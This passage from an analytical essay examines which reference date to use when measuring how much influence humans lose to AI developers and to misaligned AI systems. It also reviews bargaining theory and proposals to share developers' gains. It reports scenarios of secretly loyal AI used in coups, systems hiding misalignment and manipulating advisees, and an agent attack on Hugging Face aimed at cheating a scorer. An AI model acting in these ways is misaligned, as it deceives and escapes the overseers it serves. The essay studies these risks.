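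Greenblatt's argument mainly supports the claim that humans can keep their total share of influence, while much of Duvenaud's worry concerns which humans will hold it. A one-time shift from the public to developers does not much threaten the total, but it is why the reference date matters for the public. In the three-date example, developers take 11 points from the public before deployment. If no more influence moved between them afterwards, a pre-AI baseline would always show this transfer, while a deployment baseline never would.

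Greenblatt's condition about saving also matters more for some people than others. Suppose all capital earns 10% a year. A household with $100,000 that spends its $10,000 return each year still has $100,000 a decade later, whereas a founder who reinvests everything doubles their fortune about every seven years. The household's savings therefore halve relative to the founder's fortune about every seven years, even though its AI is perfectly loyal and invests just as well. If the household also lost its wages to AI, it would have to start spending its capital.

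Duvenaud's question is a problem for anyone who wants a baseline that permits honest business but forbids power grabs. Motives are hard to see, and a developer that buys all the computing power it can may be doing so both to run its business and to gain power. This is an argument for limiting what developers can do with their influence, whatever their motives for acquiring it.

### Why didn't everyone invest in AI companies?

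If strategy-stealing worked well among humans, people who expected AI companies to grow could have bought shares and gained influence along with them. Wei Dai argued in 2026 that people in AI safety take the assumption too seriously, and mentioned his own failure to "steal" the strategy of investing in AI companies.

Many people couldn't invest directly in Anthropic before it listed. Gulf News described the listing as ordinary investors' first chance to bet directly on a stand-alone AI giant. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for them. By then it was worth $1.5 trillion. Investors who received shares at the offer price made 17% on the first day, while anyone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 was down 13% by the close.

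As an imperfect substitute, ordinary investors could buy shares in Google or Microsoft, which had invested in AI developers, or in Nvidia, which sold chips to those developers. All three companies got better access than ordinary investors. Anthropic's prospectus included plans for private sales worth another $26 billion to investors including them, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

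Some people could have invested in AI companies but chose not to, perhaps because they think the companies endanger the world and don't want to fund or profit from them. A LessWrong commenter also warned that owning AI stocks gives people a reason to hope for an AI boom and downplay the risks. Such scruples may be admirable, but people who act on them lose influence to people who don't share them. This is a human example of the disadvantage that Carlsmith thinks good values could have in competition with AI.

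Even someone who bought Anthropic shares at the best possible time would have matched only the founders' financial returns. Holders of the company's ordinary shares, including the founders, have 49.9% of the votes between them (Financial Express), so buying these shares can't give anyone a majority. Strategy-stealing concerns influence, so it fails here even for early buyers.

### When a developer's share becomes control

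Influence could also pass to a developer suddenly and by force. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. The paper considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

AI systems that replaced soldiers and officials could be loyal to a single leader. A military might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no rule for which comes first when they conflict. The robots would then obey illegal orders in some cases.

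A chief executive could also work in secret. Suppose the executive replaces most of the company's research staff with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, and eventually the armed forces buy some of these systems. They pass the military's tests, follow normal orders for years and then help the executive take over. Forethought notes that controlling a fraction of the armed forces may be enough, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

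Exclusive access to the best AI would make both routes easier, because a few people could use it, instead of employees who might raise the alarm, to plan, hack into military systems or design weapons. The public would also be unable to copy their strategy, so Taylor's theorem would not protect the public.

Forethought thinks the danger of a coup exists whether or not people solve alignment. If a developer's AI systems are aligned to the developer, a coup leaves humanity's total share of influence unchanged, so the strategy-stealing assumption could hold perfectly while almost everyone lost their influence. If the systems only pretend to be loyal, they might later seize power from the plotters, and humanity's total share would fall only then.

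Suppose that in the fifth year after deployment a coup cuts the public's share from 77% to 2%. The public is then 95 points below the pre-AI baseline and 82 points below the deployment baseline. An annually updated baseline shows a loss of 75 points that year and no loss in later years if the new rulers keep what they took. If the plotters instead used a powerful system privately and staged the coup before its release, a baseline set on the release date would count none of the coup as a loss.

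No baseline would help much once the coup had succeeded, since the public could no longer enforce it. Forethought proposes measures meant to work earlier. It recommends that AI companies audit their models for secret loyalties, protect the models even against senior executives and share their capabilities with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one supplier and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup. These measures limit what somebody with a 14% share could do, whether the baseline counts that share as a gain of 11 points or as no gain.

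### Proposals to return part of the gain

Several proposals would have developers share their gains with the public. OpenAI's commercial arm began in 2019 with a limit on investors' returns, and profits above the limit were to go to the nonprofit. The limit resembled a frozen baseline, because it was a fixed multiple of what investors had put in. OpenAI abolished it in the 2025 restructuring.

A limit on investors' payouts and a percentage stake can give the nonprofit very different amounts. If OpenAI eventually paid out $1 trillion and the limit for investors were $100 billion, the nonprofit would get $900 billion under the old rule and $260 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out only $100 billion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the old rule and $26 billion from its stake. With that limit, the stake is better for the nonprofit if total payouts stay below about $135 billion.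 The old rule would have given the public the most if OpenAI became extraordinarily powerful, but the company and its investors negotiated a replacement.

*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, makes a more general proposal that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits, with thresholds set as fractions of world output. This baseline moves with the world economy and needs no reference date, but it excludes gains below the threshold. If payments began at 0.1% of world output, a company would owe nothing until its profits passed roughly $100 billion a year, and by then it might have enormous influence.

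Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announces a scheme with an explicit baseline. The company will commit 5% of its shares to a new fund if stockholders approve, and the board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set level. Anthropic had not disclosed that level when Sultan and Shah reported the plan in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* in October 2026.

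Suppose that Anthropic reaches $3 trillion and each step is half the baseline. A baseline of $1 trillion allows four steps, so the fund could hold 13% of the shares. A baseline of $1.5 trillion allows only two, so the fund could hold 9%, which is worth $120 billion less. Either way, Anthropic would wholly own the fund, so the fund would pass on money without giving the public control of the shares.

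Amodei has suggested paying for a universal basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains (Fortune (2026)). Neither tax would rely on a company's generosity. A capital gains tax measures each investor's gain from the day they bought the asset, so each investor has a separate reference date. Founders paid almost nothing for their shares, so nearly all of the shares' value counts as gain, whereas someone who bought at the listing owes tax only on later growth. In the United States, heirs can usually treat the value of shares at the owner's death as their purchase price. If a family never sells, the baseline is therefore updated once a generation, and no capital gains tax is owed on earlier gains.

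A public wealth fund would own shares on behalf of citizens. If it bought them at the market price, developers would keep all their gains so far, and the public would share only in future growth. Buying 10% of both OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $300 billion. If the government instead required the companies to give the fund new shares for free, the public would also recover part of the past gains, at the expense of all existing shareholders, including people who had bought stock the week before.

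Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth (Fortune), or about $130 billion at the first day's closing price. The pledge needs no baseline, because it covers their wealth regardless of when they gained it. But the founders can give away shares without giving up votes. Amodei can still vote about 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds (accounts for charitable giving), and the founders could give away all their ordinary shares without reducing Founder LLC's 50.1%.

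## How does each choice treat influence held by misaligned systems?

Gains by misaligned systems reduce humanity's total share of influence, unlike gains by developers. The reference date therefore matters here even to someone who doesn't care how humans divide influence among themselves.

It is difficult to tell how much these systems have gained, because a system can have influence without owning anything.

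### Resources, authority and advice

A misaligned system might hold resources itself, such as money in an account it controls or computers it has broken into. It might also have authority that people delegated to it and cannot take back. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes people who let an AI make high-level decisions because they expect it to serve their goals, but it pursues a different goal and does not stop when they tell it to. Or a system might steer resources that humans still own by giving the owners bad advice. Christiano has imagined wealthy people who want to improve the world, but whose advisers only manipulate them into believing they have.

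The table splits the misaligned systems' share in the three-date example among these kinds of influence. The split is invented too, and all figures are percentage points.

| Kind of influence | Held at deployment | Held ten years later | Loss from pre-AI baseline | Loss from deployment baseline | Average yearly loss with annual updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources the systems hold themselves | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
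| Authority that people cannot recall | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Human resources steered by advice | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 2 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |

Only the pre-AI baseline counts all the influence held by misaligned systems as a loss, and only if the measure of influence includes more than ownership. Humans would still legally own 98% of everything ten years after deployment, so ownership records would show a loss of 2 percentage points instead of 10.

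Influence through advice is the hardest to measure, since most of the advice may be good. Suppose a pension fund lets an AI adviser choose where to invest $100 billion, and $90 billion goes where an honest adviser would have put it. The system has steered only $10 billion, but to know that, someone has to work out what honest advice would have been.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano lists persuasion as a weakness even for people whose AI is perfectly loyal. If the AI's goal is to do whatever its user wants, an attacker can redirect it by changing what the user wants. Users could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but many would be unwilling to live that way. Christiano also worries that some values are easier to argue for than others. A brute-force search might turn up an argument that persuades people to make the universe as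 complex as possible, while people with subtler values might have no equally persuasive argument in reply. Humanity could lose a lot of influence this way while keeping all its property.

### How much can one mistake cost?

If strategy-stealing works, humans who accidentally transfer influence to a misaligned system lose what they handed over and, in expectation, nothing more. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* says that if humans gave away half of their influence this way, they could achieve only half of the future's potential value, but it does not class even that as an existential catastrophe. A pre-AI baseline would show a loss of 50 percentage points, and under the assumption that loss should not grow.

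That limit applies to each mistake, and humans could make several. If each mistake takes away a tenth of what they still have, seven mistakes leave them with about 48%, and Taylor's theorem no longer guarantees them anything. A pre-AI baseline would show a loss of 52 points. A deployment baseline would leave out any mistakes made before deployment. If the mistakes happened in different years, a baseline updated annually would never show a loss of more than 10 points.

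Copying also works better against some kinds of influence than others. If a system makes money by trading, people can open accounts and trade the same way. But a country has only one electricity grid, so if a system gains irrevocable control of it, nine groups of humans cannot each do the same, and they have to take the grid back or do without it.

Christiano worried that people might willingly give resources to unaligned AI, which is one reason to expect repeated mistakes. He distinguished this from merely opting out of the competition. Someone who spends a fortune on parties leaves misaligned systems with less competition, but giving them the fortune also makes them richer. He thought such gifts could happen even after researchers understood alignment, because plenty of people might be using AI for something else. The gifts could therefore continue long after powerful AI is deployed.

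However, Christiano notes that a large majority of humans could stop a misaligned system, for instance by shutting it down. If a minority gained influence by saving more for the long run, the majority could tax savers to recover some of the difference.

To stop a misaligned system, though, the majority has to find it, agree to act and bear the consequences. A system with secret resources is hard to find, and one that runs the grid is hard to remove without serious disruption. One that advises voters and officials may convince them that nothing is wrong. The system might also make threats. In one of Christiano's examples, agents with 1% of influence threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the other 99% cannot copy that strategy. He had no strong view about how serious this problem is.

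If humans did take back all 10 points, a pre-AI baseline would show that they had recovered what they lost, while an annually updated baseline would make the recovery look like a new gain of 10 points.

### Would AI systems get rich by doing their jobs?

Misaligned systems might gain influence without anyone making an unusual mistake. Economists call someone who hires help a "principal" and the person hired an "agent". Agents must earn enough to make a job worth taking, but they often earn more, because principals can't check everything agents know and do. This extra is called an agency rent. Suppose a manager would run a factory for $100,000 a year. The owner can't tell laziness from bad luck, so she has to add a $30,000 bonus, the agency rent, to make hard work worthwhile. An AI system's rent might instead be computing power that it diverts to its own purposes while it works.

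In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson read Christiano as predicting that more capable AI systems would collect such large rents that people would end up far worse off. Hanson expected rents to grow roughly in proportion to the amount of work that agents do. Economists have found many things that make agents harder to manage, such as hidden actions and the ability to coordinate with other agents, but he knew of no finding that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents and usually predict modest rents. Hanson gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, and thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse with smarter ones.

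Christiano answered that his scenario didn't require unusually high rents. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively rich, and humans would have rivals for the first time. People could be better off in absolute terms and still have a smaller share of influence, much as China's growth can make Americans richer while reducing their country's relative power.

Both arguments can be right. Suppose AI systems keep 1% of the world's income as rent and save all of it. Humans get the other 99% and save a fifth of that, or 19.8% of world income. The systems then account for nearly 5% of all new savings (1/20.8). If world income doubles, the rents double too, as Hanson would expect, and people are much richer. But humanity's share of total wealth still falls from 100% towards 95%. It drops further if AI systems also reinvest all their returns while people spend most of theirs.

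Human managers also earn rents, but those rents remain part of humanity's total influence. When a misaligned system replaces a human manager, humanity loses the same rent. Under a pre-AI baseline, all the rents that such systems have saved up count as lost influence. Updating the baseline annually would split that loss into small yearly losses that might never attract attention.

The size of the rents is uncertain. AI systems are cheap to copy, and competition among them could push rents down, unless the copies cooperated with each other against their employers. An AI system also has to be able to save what it earns, and it may have no way to do so if its owner switches it off after every task. Principal-agent models can help estimate what an agent earns, but they don't cover what it later does with the money. Most also assume that courts can enforce contracts, so they offer little reassurance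 about a system strong enough to ignore a court.

### What if nobody knew that a system was misaligned?

The examples so far assume that the recorded shares are correct. But a misaligned system may behave well for years, and its influence will appear in the records as human influence until someone discovers that the system is misaligned.

Suppose everyone in the three-date example believes on the day of deployment that all AI systems are aligned. They record humanity's share as 100%, although misaligned systems already hold 2%. Ten years later someone discovers the misalignment, and a new measurement puts humanity's share at 90%.

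The pre-AI baseline needs no correction, because no misaligned system held any influence on that date and 100% was the right figure for humanity's share. Only the current share has to be measured again, which is a considerable advantage over the later dates.

Correcting the deployment baseline lowers it to 98%, which reduces the measured loss from 10 points to 8. Humans would therefore have a weaker claim after discovering that they had been deceived. If the baseline determined who could keep what, a misaligned system would also have a reason to say it had been misaligned all along, because it could then keep anything it held on the reference date. People could leave the baseline at 100% and count all 10 points, but the rule would then give a better answer only because it relied on incorrect records.

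With annual updates, whether anyone acts on a hidden loss depends on the year in which it is recorded. If people leave the old figures alone, humanity's share stays at 100% for nine years and then drops by 10 points in one. If they revise the old figures, the loss after deployment is 0.8 points a year. A rule that requires action whenever humanity loses more than one point in a year would apply in the first case and never in the second. An alarm works better if it counts a hidden loss in the year it is discovered, but a history of who held influence should count the loss when it happened, so people would need to keep both sets of figures.

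In many legal systems, the time limit for suing over a concealed fraud often starts when the victim discovers it, or reasonably should have, rather than when it happened. Likewise, a deployment baseline or a yearly reset could exclude any influence that a system gained while hiding its goals. Humans could then still dispute the first 2 points after discovering the deception. This seems the fairest correction, but setting the later baselines would then require looking at how systems got their influence, as courts look at what happened before a critical date.

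Applying the rule would also require finding out when a system became misaligned. METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, wants independent researchers to investigate such questions after an AI system misbehaves. The researchers would ask whether the system had deceived people and whether particular training runs had caused its behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

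### What did the agents at Hugging Face keep?

After OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers, Greenblatt and two METR staff members, spent six days at OpenAI on a narrower investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. These agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test, so that they could cheat.

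These agents briefly controlled somebody else's computers, which is influence of the first kind. Wijk and colleagues didn't determine whether the agents kept any of that influence, because the extent of the security breach was outside the scope of their investigation. Their findings look more like temporary control than a lasting gain. The attack slowed after many of the agents' runs ended, including those of the main coordinators, and after the agents had found little that would help them cheat.

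An agent that has stopped running can't use what it took, but others may still be able to use what it left behind. During the incident, new agents learned from what other agents had posted on a shared message board. In principle, passwords or access could also outlast the agents that obtained them. If nothing lasted, the attack would not affect humanity's share under any of the three baselines unless someone measured that share during the attack.

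The investigation also shows how unreliable the evidence for such measurements can be. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had disguised as something else. The investigators found only cases that were small tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. The three of them had far too much material to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. Around 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. The investigators did not catch it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. If it had misled them, it would have gained influence of the third kind over the people trying to measure AI influence.

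OpenAI and the investigators had also agreed to leave out how the behaviour arose in training. Their report therefore cannot show when these systems became misaligned, and correcting the baseline would require that date.

### Paying misaligned systems on purpose

People might also give influence to misaligned systems deliberately, in exchange for help. *Making deals with early schemers* (Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris, Redwood Research, 2025) considers an AI that hides its real goals but has almost no chance of taking over. More capable systems will soon replace it, and they may have entirely different goals, so humans could be the best partners available to it.

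Under the proposed deal, the AI would reveal that it is misaligned, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws it knows about. In return, its developer would give money to a foundation that spends it as the AI wishes, provided that this does no harm. Most of the money would stay invested until better technology could show whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. To allow that check, the developer would have to preserve the AI and the records of its actions. Both would also help anyone who later had to correct a baseline.

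Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports that experts disagree about what such a deal would involve and whether the idea deserves consideration. One problem is whether an AI can trust developers, who control most of what it sees. If negotiations failed, they would remember anything it had revealed, while it would normally forget the conversation. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests prioritizing deals that people can verifiably complete soon, so that the AI needn't rely on long-term promises.

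The price depends mainly on how the AI feels about risk. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over, values resources in direct proportion to their amount and gets nothing if it fails. Even if it trusted humans completely, they would have to offer it more than half of all resources. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that companies train their systems to prefer a modest payment to a gamble on a huge one. In its main example, an AI with wealth of *w* dollars has utility

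*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

which can never exceed 1. A 50% chance of taking over is therefore worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will really pay it *x* dollars, cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)). That is more than 0.5 once *x* is about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. Paying this would hardly change humanity's share. But companies would have to succeed in giving a misaligned AI this attitude to risk, although they had failed to give it the goals they intended. An AI that was nearly certain of victory would also still rebel.

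Without such training, humans might have to promise AIs a very large share of future resources to make a deal work. Finnveden's *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* (2025) gives an example in which humans sincerely offer an AI half of all future resources. They have perhaps a 50% chance of keeping the promise, and the AI halves the offer's value again because it can't be sure that the evidence is real. The offer is then worth about 12.5% of all resources to the AI, which is enough to deter it from a takeover attempt that has a 10% chance of success. Finnveden is hesitant about offering that much. He is more hopeful about deals with AIs that disagree with each other, because each may have more to gain from humans than from a rival's victory.

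Promising AI systems a share of influence can leave humans better off in expectation and still count as a loss against a pre-AI baseline. Suppose humans hold 100% of influence and have a 20% chance of losing everything, so they keep 80% in expectation. If promising AI systems 5% cuts the risk to 10%, humans keep 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% in expectation, which is 5.5 points more. But if they make the promise and avoid losing everything, they end up 5 points below the pre-AI baseline, whereas they would have stayed level with it if they had refused the deal and been lucky.

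Under the deployment baseline, the same deal counts as a loss if humans transfer the 5% the day after deployment, but not if they transfer it the day before. Annual updates count it as a loss only in the year of the transfer. To judge whether the deal was good, people have to make a different comparison, between the share they can expect with the deal and the share they could have expected without it.

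In general, if a deal reduces the chance of losing everything from *p* to *q*, it raises humanity's expected share as long as the share given away is less than

(*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*)

In the example this is 0.1/0.9, so humans could offer up to about 11%. A less effective deal would justify a much smaller offer. Finnveden roughly estimated the effect of an AI company promising 10% of its shares to pay AI systems. He multiplied a 15% chance that the promise would win over a given AI by one half, because another AI might have helped anyway, and by a 17-point fall in takeover risk if it worked. He then multiplied by 20%, the chance that AI systems would often be misaligned and hide it, and by 55%, because people might discover this without a deal. The result is a cut in risk of about 0.14 percentage points. If the risk started at 20%, the formula would justify giving up about 0.17% of all influence.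 Ten per cent of a company that held 1% of all influence would be less than that, but ten per cent of one that held 5% would be more. The expected loss would be smaller if the company had to pay only when misaligned systems helped.

This formula can't distinguish rewarding help from giving in to blackmail. A system that created a 10% risk of disaster and then offered to remove it would look just as valuable as one that warned humans about somebody else's plot. Finnveden sees a similar danger in promising each AI enough that it won't regret having helped. A ruthless paperclip maximiser would get more than a staple maximiser with scruples about harming people, because the ruthless one had more to gain from betrayal. AI systems might even make themselves more aggressive to get more. Rewarding results instead would require yet another baseline, since people would have to decide what would have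 happened without each AI's contribution, and Finnveden considers it very unclear what that baseline should be.

### Do AI systems have a claim to a share?

Everything above treats influence held by a misaligned system as influence that humans lost. One could object that this wrongs the system if it is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter for its own sake). The pre-AI baseline gives AI systems no share because none existed that could hold influence, but people would not accept the same reason for denying a share to children born after the reference date.

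Finnveden thinks that if AI systems are moral patients, treating them purely as property would be bad, and that honestly offering them payment and alternatives to working for humans would improve matters. *Risk-Averse AIs* gives the possibility that they are moral patients as a reason to pay them far more than the minimum needed to prevent a rebellion. Forethought's *Project Ideas* suggests researching which unaligned systems humans might have moral reasons to empower.

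But deserving good treatment does not automatically entitle someone to influence. A young child has a strong claim to food, safety and affection, but no claim to a vote. An AI system that can suffer might be entitled to protection from suffering without being entitled to 2% of the future. It could still need some influence if nobody else could be trusted to protect it, which is one reason adults insist on having a vote.

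Christiano feels more obliged to future humans than to AI systems. He is inclined to accept that later generations will have different values, partly because he might well have been born into one of them and partly because earlier generations gave way to his. He finds it much less clear when he should feel the same empathy for an AI. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that AI systems have no claim to influence, and people could change their minds as they learned more about particular systems.

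If every individual got an equal share of influence, a developer or an AI system could gain influence just by running more copies, a problem that doesn't arise with children. For example, if 8 billion people shared influence equally with 72 billion copies of an AI, the copies would hold 90% of it. Anyone who wants to give AI systems a share therefore has to decide whether copies count separately, and choosing a reference date doesn't settle that.

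The later baselines don't treat AI systems more fairly either. A deployment baseline would let misaligned systems keep the 2% they held at deployment but give nothing to a gentle, cooperative system that hadn't taken any influence. Annual updates would reward whichever systems had most recently gained influence, including those that gained it by deceiving people or other AI systems. If AI systems have moral claims, those claims presumably depend on what the systems are like and how others treat them, not on how much influence they acquired before a certain date.

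A pre-AI baseline can accommodate claims that some AI systems deserve influence, if people use it only as a record. They could note that humanity once held 100% of influence, decide that certain AI systems deserve 5%, and give it to them openly. Humanity's share would then be 5 points lower, but no one would have stolen that influence or otherwise wronged humanity.

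## Is any reference date non-arbitrary?

Each group could find plausible reasons for the date that suits it best. If people used the baseline as a target, the public would want a date before transformative AI, while developers and misaligned systems would want one late enough to include their gains. A date is non-arbitrary only if it has some justification besides the advantage it gives a group. Christiano and Xu don't discuss what could justify a date, but four tests seem reasonable.

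The reason for choosing a date should hold no matter who gains from it. Someone who defends the day of deployment, for example, should still defend it if the public, rather than developers, had gained 11 points beforehand. Nobody should be able to improve their baseline by grabbing influence early or relabelling an event. People also have to be able to measure the shares held on that date. Finally, moving the date by a year or two should not change who lost what to whom, because the verdict would then depend more on the date than on what happened.

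| Test | Before transformative AI | Deployment of powerful AI | Updated yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reason independent of who gains | Yes for humanity's total; unclear for its division among humans | Good for a forecast, weak for a standard | Only if most recent changes were fair |
| Resistance to manipulation | Good, if the date has already passed | Poor, since developers control releases and can race | Poor, since every reset rewards recent gains |
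| Measurability | The total needs no measurement; the division needs old records | Hidden misalignment can distort it | Recent data, but errors can exceed the yearly change |
| A verdict that survives small shifts | Yes for the total, not always for the division | Not always | Yes for the day of the reset, no for the interval |

In the three-date example, developers took more influence from the public than misaligned systems did if the count starts before transformative AI, but less if it starts at deployment. If the changes before deployment happened steadily over ten years, moving the reference date back from deployment by a little over two years would reverse the answer. People who disagree about which model was the first powerful one could easily choose dates that far apart.

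If the baseline is reset periodically, moving the reset from January to June hardly matters. But resetting it every two years instead of every year doubles each reported loss of human influence, from 0.8 to 1.6 points. That would trigger a rule requiring action above one point, even though humans were losing influence at the same rate.

Humanity held 100% of influence before any misaligned AI system existed. That baseline passes all four tests as a record of what humans held. It is more doubtful as a claim about what they are entitled to, because humans would be choosing a date when their rivals could not yet have held any influence. No date passes all four tests as a baseline for how influence is divided among humans. The choice between 1950 and 2015 depends on which later changes people want to count, which is usually what they disagree about.

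### What would the parties agree to?

Another approach, from bargaining theory, is to ask what division the parties would accept. John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* considers two people who can cooperate to mutual benefit in more than one way. The result depends on their disagreement point, which is what each gets if they don't agree.

Nash imposed four conditions on the solution. The parties don't pass up an outcome that both would prefer. The units used to measure each party's preferences don't affect the result. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the result either. Parties in identical positions get the same. The only rule that satisfies all four conditions is to choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

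Suppose humans and misaligned systems divide 100 units of influence, and conflict would leave each with half its current share. If humans hold *h*, conflict leaves them with *h*/2 and the systems with 50 − *h*/2. If humans get *x* in the agreement, the product of the gains is

(*x* − *h*/2) × (50 + *h*/2 − *x*)

This is largest when the two gains are equal, at *x* = 25 + *h*/2. An agreement saves the 50 units that conflict would destroy, and each side gets 25 of them on top of what it would have had after fighting.

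With the shares of influence from before transformative AI, when humans held 100% and AI systems held none, humans get 75% and the systems still get 25%. With the shares at deployment, 98% and 2%, the split is 74% to 26%. With the shares ten years after deployment, 90% and 10%, it is 70% to 30%. The choice of date changes the result by at most five percentage points.

We should be suspicious of that last result, because a system with no influence could hardly start a war that destroys half of humanity's influence. The figures depend heavily on what conflict would do and on each side's bargaining power.

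| What conflict does | Bargaining power | Split from 100/0 | Split from 98/2 | Split from 90/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves each side half its share | Equal | 75/25 | 74/26 | 70/30 |
| Leaves each side 90% of its share | Equal | 95/5 | 93.2/6.8 | 86/14 |
| Destroys everything | Equal | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Costs humans twice the systems' share, and the systems everything | Equal | 100/0 | 97/3 | 85/15 |
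| Leaves each side half its share | In proportion to shares | 100/0 | 98/2 | 90/10 |

The date matters more if the damage a system can do grows with its influence, as in the fourth row, than if everyone keeps their share. If conflict destroys everything, the date doesn't matter.

Equal bargaining power comes from Nash's condition about parties in identical positions, which economists can drop to give each party its own weight. *Bargaining via Weber's law* (2024), which derives Nash's solution from a psychological law about how people perceive changes, also covers the weighted version. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, showed that unequal weights arise when one side consists of several identical bargainers. This fits Christiano's argument, because he divides humanity into 99 groups, each as large as the AI. If every 1% of influence counts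 as a separate bargainer, the two sides divide the gains from peace in proportion to their shares, which gives the split in the last row. The number of bargainers therefore matters more than the date in this example, and bargaining theory doesn't determine that number.

Philosophers disagree about whether equal bargaining power needs a moral defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, some think it follows from the parties' rationality, while Thrasher (2014) objects that it is a substantive assumption that a theory based only on self-interest isn't entitled to make.

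The split also depends on each side's attitude to risk. The table's figures hold if both value every unit of influence equally. If humans' utility were the square root of their influence, so that each extra unit mattered less than the last, they would get about 74 instead of 75 in the first case.

Threats make matters worse. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extends the theory to parties who can choose what they will do if talks fail. In the example, humans get 50 plus half of how much more they would have left after a conflict than the systems would. If the split starts at 98/2, ordinary conflict leaves humans with 49 and the systems with 1, so the systems get 26 by agreement. If the systems can commit to a fight that destroys another 10 of the humans' units and their own last one, conflict leaves 39 and 0, and the systems' share of the agreement rises to 30.5. If they can commit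 to destroying everything, they get 50, which is what the extortionists in Christiano's example demand. A disagreement point based on threats clearly fails the test of resisting manipulation.

Nash's bargaining theory doesn't provide a reference date. The disagreement point is what would happen if talks failed now, so the calculation starts from the shares held at the time of the talks. Humans would therefore do best to negotiate early, and an AI system that was growing stronger would do best to wait.

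### Buchanan starts from conflict

The economist James Buchanan thought that agreements have to start from what people could get by fighting. In *Constitutional Contract*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines two people who share an island with no law. Each can produce food, steal the other's or guard their own. Each adjusts to the other until neither can do better by changing only their own behavior. Buchanan calls what they then hold the "natural distribution", a term he takes from Winston Bush.

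This distribution may be very unequal, but both people would be better off if they put less effort into stealing and guarding, so they have a reason to disarm. Buchanan argues that they can't negotiate before the natural distribution has settled, because until then neither knows what they would have without a deal.

Buchanan gives no special standing to John Locke's starting point, which many people would prefer, where each person keeps what they produce. Someone who steals well and farms badly may do better in anarchy than under Locke's rule, and would then refuse the rule. Buchanan notes that the same can happen if one person has scruples about stealing and the other has none. The better farmer may then have to hand over goods before the two can agree on property. In *Something Troubling in James Buchanan’s Theory*, Lemieux (2014) calls a passage about such transfers "intriguing or troubling".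 In extreme cases Buchanan's contract resembles slavery, and the weak accept it because it leaves them slightly more than anarchy would.

Power can also shift after people have made an agreement. The next chapter, *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, gives an example in which A would have 10 units in anarchy and B would have 2. Disarmament gives each of them 5 more, leaving them with 15 and 7. Later, A comes to believe that anarchy would now leave them with 6 each. The old agreement has become fragile, because B has less to lose by breaking it. Buchanan thinks A may willingly move to 13 and 9 to make the arrangement safer. In a larger society, the state may become reluctant to enforce rights that differ too much from what their owners could now win in a struggle.

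Buchanan did not discuss AI, but applying this reasoning to it favours an updated baseline. As misaligned systems grew stronger, the share that humans could safely claim would shrink, and a record of what they held in 2015 would give them no extra bargaining power. A baseline set at deployment would be relevant only while the balance of power stayed as it was that day.

But Buchanan denies that he is defending the status quo. When he writes "We start from here", he means that any change has to begin with existing arrangements, even though almost everyone would prefer different ones. His starting point is therefore better for predicting which agreements will last than for judging losses. John Rawls objected that unconstrained bargains of this kind give "to each according to his threat advantage".

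### Gauthier removes unfair gains first

In *Morals by Agreement*, the philosopher David Gauthier (1986) rejects both Buchanan's starting point and Harsanyi's threat point. He wants the initial position to exclude anything people gained by making others worse off. He calls this condition the "proviso", after Locke's requirement that anyone who takes something from the commons leave "enough, and as good" for others.

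Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, reports two of Gauthier's objections to Buchanan. Buchanan relies on the threat of a return to conflict, which isn't credible because conflict would benefit nobody. And if victims give a successful predator a better deal, they invite others to prey on them before bargaining. The same incentive would start a race for influence before deployment. More generally, Gauthier argues that fair procedures lead to an impartial outcome "only from an impartial initial position" (quoted in Lehning, *Right Constraints?*).

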